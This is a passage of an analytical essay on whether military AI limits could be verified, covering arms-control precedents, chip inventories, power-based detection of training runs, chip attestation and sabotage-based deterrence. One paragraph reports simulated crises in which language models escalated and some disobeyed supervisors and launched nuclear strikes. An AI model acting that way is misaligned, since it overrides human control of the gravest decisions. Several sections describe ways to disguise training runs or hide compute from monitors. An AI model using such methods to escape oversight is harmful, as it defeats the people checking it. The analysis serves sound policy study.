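The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The term q appears on the left because Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides learn at once when an arming effort succeeds. With illustrative values of q = 0.1, G = 100 and k = 1, the expected gain from cheating is 9. If S is 20, the deal can hold if the chance of detection is at least 39 per cent.

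Inspections raise the chance of detection, d, but they can also lower S, the amount the deal saves. If the monitoring state learns from them where to aim, it would lose less in a conflict, so the deal saves less. Other things equal, d would have to be at least 89 per cent if S fell to 10, and even certain detection would not be enough if S fell to 8.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had no banned weapons programme left, but the obstruction made other governments think that it did, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Most Cold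 War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Some governments may have used secrecy as an excuse to avoid limits they disliked for other reasons, but Iraq's behaviour is hard to explain that way because refusing inspections did it so much harm.

The political uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*.

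The trade-off is more severe for software because a close inspection could make the program useless. Suppose a navy says its sonar program can recognise only attack submarines, and lets a rival's inspectors examine a copy to prove it. The rival could test the copy with recordings of its own boats, learn which sounds the program misses, and change its machinery or decoys accordingly. It could also keep the copy and use it. Counting the hatches on a submarine does not show a rival how to counter the submarine or give the rival one to use.

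The training data might be even more sensitive. Recordings of the rival's submarines would suggest where the navy's sensors are and how well they pick up sound. The navy would probably also include recordings of its own submarines, so that the program did not mistake them for the enemy's, and those recordings would help the rival hunt them.

An inspection that spoiled a program for finding missile submarines would help crisis stability in one respect, because the program would no longer threaten anyone's ability to retaliate. But its owner may also need it to protect convoys from attack submarines, and would be unlikely to agree to an inspection that ruined it for both purposes.

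Coe and Vaynman's assumption that successful cheating becomes obvious also fits software badly. Other governments would eventually notice a new fleet of submarines, but they might never learn that a tracking program had started to work. A limit on software would therefore depend even more on detecting cheating early.

### Two missiles and a neutron detector

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union faced a smaller version of this problem. The INF Treaty required both to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (US State Department, 1987). It banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had a longer range. Both missiles travelled on trucks, and Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that their first stages were identical. A factory at Votkinsk had made both, according to The Moscow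 Times (2012). American inspectors had to be sure that no SS-20 was hidden inside the slightly larger SS-25.

American negotiators wanted a test that would work on a closed launch canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. After long discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons. The inspectors compared each reading with benchmark measurements that a special team had taken in the summer of 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

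*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes this as the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear parts. Sandia later built new neutron detectors for New START inspectors, who used them to confirm that objects were not nuclear, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018).

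The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 because of its range, but inspectors checked for the missile by counting neutrons from its warheads. This worked because the SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 reliably differed in their number of warheads, and because the inspectors had an agreed standard to compare with each reading. The Soviet Union also did not have to open the missile's canister. A test for AI could likewise measure a substitute for the forbidden capability, but the substitute would have to be just as reliable and reveal as little.

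Satellites and neutron detectors produce physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement shows in advance what an AI model will do, including whether it will escalate a conflict. Researchers are trying to translate the internal workings of models into terms people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts in the field would generally accept.

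In some experiments, language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in the first study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. These simulations are weak evidence about a real military system, which would use different models and safeguards. They support the narrower point that testers could not reliably predict what the models would do.

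If that is also true of military systems, a government could break an agreement without meaning to. A navy knows how many warheads it has put on a missile and can declare the number honestly, even if nobody believes it, whereas a government that let an AI system choose when to attack a network could not be sure it was keeping its promise.

The lack of a test for behaviour matters most for rules about what AI may decide, such as a ban on AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command systems. It matters less for a program that finds submarines, because that program is dangerous when it works as intended. A rival mainly needs to know whether it exists and how well it works.

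### Which limits would leave evidence?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford University concludes that a limit on AI for nuclear command, or for any military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He accepts that nuclear states would benefit if all of them gave up AI that helped with a disarming first strike. But he points out that AI development happens indoors, where satellites cannot observe it, and mostly for civilian purposes. Inspectors inside the building would have to read the code running on each computer, and a determined cheater could easily disguise what the code was for.

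After the First World War, the victors could send inspectors into German factories whenever they liked. Vaynman and Volpe describe how the inspectors often could not tell machines for general use from machines for making weapons, because many were suitable for both. One firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment. Germany had to accept these inspections because it had lost the war, and a nuclear power today would be unlikely to allow anything as intrusive.

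Lin instead recommends that each state restrain its own use of AI, for example by preferring applications that leave people time to check the results. This could make accidents less likely, but it would do little to reassure a rival, which could not verify that restraint any more easily than compliance with a treaty.

His argument is convincing for rules about what software a state may write or run on its own computers. He goes too far in extending it to every military limit on AI, because some limits restrict hardware or conduct, which leave evidence outside the computer.

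A cap on ground-based interceptors is the best example of a limit that can be verified. Vaynman and Volpe rate air and missile defences as easy to distinguish from anything civilian, and states have used their own intelligence to verify limits on strategic defences. Interceptors in space would be harder to verify because a satellite that carries one may resemble a satellite that doesn't. The same ambiguity troubled the anti-satellite talks. Still, a deployment as large as the 100,000 space interceptors Pimpale imagines would be hard for a rival to miss.

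Limits on conduct vary more in how easily they can be verified. A drone that enters an exclusion area can be detected, at least near the owner's coast, and the breach would come to light before any war. An intrusion into a nuclear command network may also leave traces, but they would probably not show whether a person or a program decided to start it. A ban on all such intrusions would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on AI-initiated ones. Verifying a compute ceiling requires knowing what the chips are doing as well as how many there are, and a state could hide a training run by not announcing it.

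Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour when they cannot verify limits on a technology. They acknowledge that a state can then respond to a breach only after the damage is done. Such a late response would be useless for enforcing a promise not to launch a disarming strike. The delay is more acceptable for peacetime breaches, such as planting malicious code or sending drones into a sanctuary, because the victim may still have time to protect its forces.

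## What monitoring could support a limit on AI?

A military AI project needs chips, electricity and skilled people. To threaten nuclear forces, it also needs machines at sea, in the air or in orbit. A rival can observe some of these. Recent technical work on verification mostly concerns chips, because outsiders can count them more easily than any other part of AI.

### Chips and their owners

Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms supply the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record every new chip and follow it to the data centre that installs it.

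Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research organisation Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

A good inventory would show roughly how much computing power a rival could divert to military research in an emergency, but not what any chip was being used for. The missing million chips are also 2,000 times the 500 needed for the submarine-recognition project in the earlier example.

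Tracking chips would also need China's cooperation. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that commits them to work together against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). This could make it easier to track chips around the world. But China did not sign, and it is trying to build its own chip industry, so a reciprocal inventory would also have to cover Chinese factories.

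### Large data centres and their electricity

A large data centre produces a lot of heat. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of one image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. A 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

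Electricity records have the same problem. The world may have 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a state were trying to hide it. The eight proposals for international agreements that they compared deal mostly with controlling known sites, although the search for hidden ones is likely to fail first.

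Power readings can also show what kind of work a known data centre is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that chips training a large model alternate, about once a second, between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference, which means running a trained model, has no such steady rhythm. The training rhythm drifts as equipment heats up or slows down, so the researchers tracked it with a method borrowed partly from passive sonar.

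In simulations, five minutes of meter readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The most effective of eight ways of disguising a run hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model.

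These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. A meter also cannot show what a model is for. Training a chatbot and training a sonar program could produce similar readings, and a navy's use of the finished sonar program to search for submarines is inference, which the meter is designed not to flag.

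### Records that a rival could check

An operator could keep records of its training runs and let the other side check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, and external sensors such as power meters. The others rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. A cheater would have to get past all six. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a small military project could fall outside the scheme.

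The most ambitious idea is cryptographic attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it has run. It depends on secure boot, a feature that allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues outline a procedure that would work roughly like this:

1. Each chip holds a secret signing key that its owner cannot read or change. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signature.
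2. When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the model and data will be.
3. The system software compares this declaration with the code and data that the chip actually uses.
4. The chip signs a certificate stating, for example, that particular code and data produced a particular model. The certificate can identify each of these by a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
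5. The chip keeps a count of its certificates, so that the operator cannot quietly delete one.
6. If the agreement requires a test of the model, the chip runs it in a sealed mode known as Confidential Computing and reports only the result.

The other side would learn how large the job was, whether it matched the declaration and whether the model passed the test, without seeing the model, the code or the data. It could also add up the hours on all the certificates and compare the total with what the chips could provide. In a hypothetical example, 8,000 chips running for 30 days provide 5.76 million chip-hours. If the certificates account for 5.2 million, 560,000 are unaccounted for. Idle time and repairs would explain some of this, but the full gap equals nearly 780 chips working all month, more than enough for the 500-chip submarine project.

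Both sides would have to trust that nobody had extracted a signing key, that the manufacturer had not built in a back door, that the approved software did its checks properly, and that the inventory included every chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips deserve this trust. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nobody has yet solved the problem in step 3 either, which is that an operator might disguise a model or its data as something else.

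A certificate can prove that a model was trained on a certain set of data, but a limit on military AI would also require someone to establish whether that data included recordings of submarines. A test for that would probably need sample recordings, which neither navy would want to load onto the other's chips.

Some researchers would rather avoid trusting the chips at all. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which devices on the network cables commit the operator to a record of the data that passed through, while the operator stores the data. The other side can later demand a random sample. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side then rerun the sampled work on computers it trusts and that the two compare results, so a false record would have to pass checks on machines the cheater did not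 supply.

Network taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the site itself, according to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Traffic inside the centre is far heavier. Baker and colleagues calculate that recording everything from a single internal tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to rely on samples.

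### What engineers have built so far

| Stage | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| In use | Satellite images of large data centres; Confidential Computing on commercial chips; a limited open-source version of signed certificates; whistleblower programmes in other fields |
| Tested or in pilots | Power sensors on individual chips; detection of training from a whole site's power (simulation only); limits on the links between chips; network taps on a single rack |
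| Proposed | Certificates that an operator cannot delete; fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster; tamper-proof chips that refuse forbidden jobs; a register that follows every chip from factory to scrap |

*The state of the main mechanisms for monitoring compute in late 2026.*

The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Limits on the links between chips can separate training from inference, because training requires chips to exchange much more data. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* confirmed this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) remains a proposal, though parts of a similar system are under construction. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering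 firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with reruns on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo wants this technology adopted, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a set of servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes.

Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that current methods could prove which version of a model is running. This would help an inspector confirm that a navy had not replaced an approved program, if the navy allowed the inspector's equipment near the computer running it. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, a determined state could get around technical monitoring methods in general. Testing a method on a server rack or in a simulation is much easier than using it on a state that is hiding a military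 project.

Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. One precedent is the US financial regulator's programme, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection that the host may not refuse, although no member has ever done so. Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret, so it would be much less likely to expose a team of twenty naval engineers with security clearances than a company with thousands of staff.

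### Platforms and exercises

Counting drones, interceptors and satellites measures military capability more closely than counting chips does, but it misses the software that directs this equipment. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors already sell programs that assign tasks to drones automatically.

Military exercises can show how well machines and software work together. If a rival watched 30 drones follow three of a navy's own submarines for a week, it would learn more about the danger to its own boats than it could from a year of electricity bills. Governments could agree to announce large exercises like this in advance. But a navy can keep its best software out of an exercise, or stage an easy one to look more capable than it is. It can also practise in a simulator, and an attack on a command network needs no visible rehearsal. A nervous rival may also mistake an exercise for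 preparation to attack, as some Soviet commanders may have done during Able Archer.

Rules about who makes a decision are even harder to monitor. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would check compliance. Inventories, power meters and drone counts would not help, because none of them records whether a person gave the order.

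### How quickly would monitoring catch a breach?

If monitors have a chance *m* of noticing a breach in any month, independent of other months, their chance of noticing it within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. The following figures are illustrative.

| Breach | Chance of detection each month | Time to complete | Chance of detection before completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short AI project | 30% | 3 months | 66% |
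| Longer AI project | 30% | 5 months | 83% |
| Submarine programme | 5% | 5 years | 95% |
| Software change | 30% | 1 day | about 1% |

*How detection depends on the length of a breach.*

In any given month, the monitors in this example are six times as likely to notice an AI project as a submarine programme, but they are more likely to detect the submarine programme overall because they have 60 months to do so. They have almost no chance of catching a navy that changes its drones' software in a day, for instance by loading a program it developed legally for another purpose.

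The victim also needs time to respond. If it takes two months to move submarines or improve their decoys, the monitors must notice the five-month project within its first three months, and their chance of doing so drops from 83 to 66 per cent. Even if the response to new submarines takes a year, the chance of noticing them in time is 91 per cent. Similarly, Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime provides information rather than a warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after the owner has trained and copied the model.

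The assumption that each month is independent overstates the monitors' chance of catching a project. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the project is at a site they don't know about, and they have no other way of finding it, their chance of catching it cannot exceed 60 per cent, however long the project lasts.

A state can evade a limit by hiding a site, disguising the work at a declared one, dividing a project among several companies or countries, or obtaining a finished model from someone else. It can also wait until the same work requires less compute, which breaks no rule.

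### Why compute is a weakening proxy

More efficient training methods gradually weaken any limit on compute. Suppose a military model takes 10,000 chips to train today, about as many as the smallest site that satellites can reliably find would hold. If the requirement halved every nine months, the rate that Lamberth and Scharre cite for image recognition, the same job would need about 1,000 chips after two and a half years and about 100 after five, few enough to fit inside a shipping container.

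Negotiators could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but this would bring more laboratories and companies under the rules and require inspectors to find ever smaller sites. The research that improves efficiency is also hard to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. He adds that many ideas have to be tested at a larger scale to see whether they work, which gives monitors another chance to detect the research.

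Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what a model can do. Daley points out that a reasoning model can gain new abilities if its owner lets it use more computing power on each question, without another training run. He still defends monitoring large runs for the next few years, as a warning sign that may need replacing. That seems reasonable for general AI progress, but the case is weaker for the specialised programs that threaten submarines, because these may never have needed a large run.

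### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, each country has to collect data about the other's chips, and AI can extract much more from that data than the agreement requires. A series of reports giving only totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers would be in a war. Each country also has to worry about what future AI could learn from the data its rival has stored.

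Fear of this kind of spying starts what Daley calls a feedback loop. The inspected state restricts access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement within the rival state use that doubt to demand more proof, which requires more access and increases the original fear. Better AI accelerates the loop because it helps spies as well as monitors trying to detect cheating.

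The argument extends the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described, but Daley has no example yet of an AI agreement failing this way. Better monitoring has sometimes made agreement easier. Reconnaissance satellites greatly improved spying, yet they made SALT I possible because neither side had to let the other in. The loop is therefore likely to be strongest inside data centres, where a monitor needs its rival's permission and secret and civilian work may run on the same chips. It should be much weaker for drones and interceptors that satellites can count.

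Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which requires that inspectors be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state be able to verify what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore the other information would not be enough. A signed certificate stating only that a run was below the limit would nearly meet this requirement, whereas a continuous record of a site's power use would not. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but says this does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Filterability also can't limit what a rival learns from its own satellites and spies.

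Inspectors can most easily check a claim without exposing secrets when the claim reveals little about military capability. For example, they can confirm that a run used less than a certain amount of compute without learning what it was for. This is much harder with a sonar program, which a close inspection could compromise.

### How much proof is enough?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that some on-site inspections were necessary. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and Daley writes that neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a complete ban failed, partly because of this disagreement, and the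 treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle the dispute. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year and one is a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. If better seismographs cut the number of suspicious tremors to 20, the chances would rise to 15 and 35 per cent. Scientists can estimate these chances from instrument readings, but a government still has to decide whether a 15 per cent chance of exposure would deter the other side, and how bad it would be if one test went unnoticed.

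Opponents of the ban could also point to a real way of muffling an explosion and assume it would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects similar arguments over AI. Any compute threshold will leave some way to cheat, which opponents can present as proof that the agreement is worthless. He recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, so that demands for more access have to be based on evidence. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests over two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

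Two studies from a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026 also suggest that politics matters more than technology. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which, New START, has expired. Sensors and computers improved greatly over those decades, so a lack of technology can hardly explain the decline.

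In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although it covers some of the most dangerous weapons. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but the researchers think political symmetry better explains the highest scores. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the ability to demand strict checks from the other. The researchers chose the weights themselves and did not score symmetry, so this explanation is plausible rather than measured.

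They expect oversight of AI to rely on reports and on checks triggered by particular events, rather than on deep access to models and training data. For military AI, that would mean declared inventories and a right to ask questions, but no access for inspectors to the most important computers. Even modest arrangements take time to set up. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency system for telling each other about serious AI incidents. VOA's report indicates that it was still not working by mid-November.

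## Would the state that is ahead accept a limit?

A cap that protects the weaker side's ability to retaliate takes away an advantage from the stronger side. In the earlier example, a state that can track most of its rival's submarines and launchers expects to lose 0.095 of what it values if it strikes first. If tracking were capped, it would expect to lose 0.55 from the same strike, nearly six times as much. It would also lose a way to pressure its rival in peacetime, because a rival that fears a disarming strike may give way in a dispute.

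In return, the leading state gets a rival with less reason to fire early. Suppose its government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a crisis will end in its own first strike, with or without a treaty. The cap then adds 0.02 × 0.455, or about 0.009, to its expected loss. If the rival struck first, its loss would be 0.63, so the cap is worth having if it lowers the chance of that strike by more than about 1.4 percentage points. If the government instead puts the chance of its own first strike at 20 per cent, the reduction has to be more than about 14 points. States whose war plans rely on disarming an opponent are therefore the hardest to persuade. The United States, for example, planned to sink Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war, and it refused every limit on hunting them.

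### Equal costs and unequal ceilings

Pimpale argues that arms control treaties have worked only where they burdened both sides equally. If he is right, a limit on AI has poor prospects, because the United States would be giving up a lead, while China would mostly be giving up the hope of gaining one.

SALT I is consistent with Pimpale's claim, even though it allowed the Soviet Union 950 submarine launch tubes and the United States 710. The burdens on the two sides were closer than those ceilings suggest, because both followed the same replacement rule and the agreement did not restrict the American lead in bombers and warheads. SALT I shows that a limit can burden both sides equally without setting equal numbers, and without the two sides agreeing on why the numbers are fair.

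The claim is also hard to test because there is no common unit for measuring what each side gives up. An analyst who already knows the outcome can usually find a measure that fits it, showing that both sides gave up about the same if the treaty succeeded, or that they did not if it failed.

A more important difference between SALT I and a limit on AI is that SALT I froze two forces that could both already retaliate, so neither government had to give up an ability to disarm the other. If AI gave one state that ability, a cap that let the other retaliate again would intentionally change their relative strength. Douglas's rule from the interwar conferences is that states disarm only as far as their relative strength stays about the same. It predicts that the leader would refuse such a cap. If the rule holds, a cap would be easier to agree on before any state has much of a lead.

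### Why a leader might still agree

A government that is ahead may accept a limit because it doubts its lead will last. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, while a missile submarine serves for decades. If the United States accepted a ceiling on undersea drones now, the ceiling would also protect American submarines in the 2040s, when China might have better software.

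The same prospect makes the weaker side reluctant. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former American security official, who thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A state that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept a limit that reflects its current weakness. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says President Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions, though Chan considers an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely". A government that is confident in its lead can talk at less political risk, but it usually sees less value in a limit.

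A state that is ahead also has reason to fear a desperate rival. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons when Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and its lead did not prevent the crisis. The danger from a desperate rival is probably the best argument for a limit, but it is easy to undervalue, as Hayes did when he judged the Cold War proposals.

The state that is ahead could also ask for a limit on a different kind of force in return. The United States might cap its missile interceptors if China capped its warheads. China would then need fewer new warheads to get past American defences, and the United States would need fewer interceptors to keep up with Chinese missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they signed limits on missile defences and offensive missiles together. The trade would be harder to verify than a cap on interceptors alone, since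 satellite images do not show how many warheads a missile carries. It would also require China to accept a numerical limit on its nuclear forces for the first time.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of restraint that does not need the leading state's consent. According to Lonergan's summary in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), they reason that if a great power comes close to building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, this could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. They think great powers can avoid this danger only if each can credibly threaten to make a rival's project malfunction.

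The threat of sabotage is meant to deter a state from making a bid for dominance. The state would know that its rivals were watching and would expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeded, for instance by corrupting a model's training or cutting off a data centre's power. It would therefore conclude that the bid would probably fail.

Despite the similar name, this threat differs from mutual assured destruction in its timing. A missile submarine makes a crisis more stable because it can retaliate after an attack, so its owner does not need to hurry. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, so a government that waits too long can no longer use it as a threat.

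Whether this leads to an early attack depends on how quickly the chance of successful sabotage declines. In an invented example, a government sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival's project would leave it defenceless, a loss it values at 100. Sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working today but would do the government 10 units of harm, mainly through the rival's response. Acting now is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 − 10, or 6. If the government waits a year, it will know whether the project is dangerous and can leave a harmless one alone.

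| Chance that sabotage works in a year | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.2 × (80 − 10) = 14 | Wait |
| 30% | 6 | 0.2 × (30 − 10) = 4 | Act now |

*When a threat of sabotage becomes a reason to attack early (illustrative).*

In the second row, the government attacks a project that is probably harmless. The owner of a data centre has good reason to bury it, guard it or divide its work among several sites, and each step moves the rival from the first row towards the second. Mutual assured AI malfunction would therefore be stable only while both sides' projects remained easy to sabotage up to the last moment. The danger would be greater during a crisis, because a state whose data centres suddenly failed might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack, especially if its armed forces also used them.

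Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts for other reasons that states can deter one another from developing such AI. A state making a deterrent threat has to tell its rival what not to do, and nobody can yet describe the future system or name reliable signs that a rival is about to build it. If everyone believes that the system would bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be strong enough. She also questions the proposal's assumptions that a state either has the capability or does not, and that its armed forces would adopt a new system as soon as it worked. She accepts that threats against power supplies, data centres and access to chips might influence a rival, but she thinks deterring particular uses of military AI is more realistic. She cites the example of cyber attacks, where great powers have failed to discourage cyber tools in general but have done better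 at deterring specific attacks.

Lonergan's point about warning signs matters most for crisis stability. Without an agreed sign that a rival has gone too far, each government decides for itself, based on its own fears. She also notes, following Schelling, that a threat works only if the target believes it will escape punishment by complying. A state running a large civilian AI project would therefore have to show that it was not seeking dominance, which is the same verification problem that an agreement would face. A small program for finding submarines might never need a data centre large enough to attract a saboteur.

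Some scholars also question the premise. Lonergan cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help armies deceive each other more than it helps them see, so hidden nuclear forces would stay hidden. If he is right, there would be much less for sabotage to prevent.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration, which calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, wants to keep the American lead while reducing accidents. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China on 20 November and added, "whoever wins SI wins". He had also told a journalist that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States must stay ahead, and that keeping humans involved in major military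 operations had nothing to do with competition. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

These statements are more consistent than they may sound. The administration will discuss rules against accidents that neither side wants, but it resists rules that would narrow the American lead. A cap on interceptors or on tracking submarines would reduce a military advantage, so it is the kind of rule Washington resists. The American armed forces are also expanding their use of autonomous systems. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

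China talks more about shared risk. In a 2021 position paper, it warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage "global strategic balance and stability" (quoted in Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks together and keep it under human control. But China is also competing, and its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

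China objects when the United States restricts its access to technology in the name of security. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the move. A ceiling on compute could look to China like the same policy presented as a safety measure, since it would keep China in second place and leave American firms with the better chips. China would have less reason to suspect a cap on interceptors, because the United States would give up more.

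Chinese commentary has also sought a larger role for China in writing the rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, calls for China to take full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to have a voice. It also urges the two governments to define a "major risk" before they go further. Agreeing on a definition would be sensible groundwork for a limit, but it would not commit either side to one.

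Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the American case against any limit in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, since American law would hold American companies to a treaty while Communist Party officials ignored it in China. The other reason they give is that China is behind in foundation models and advanced hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They compare Chinese promises with Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and with the Soviet compliance record. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people instead of negotiating.

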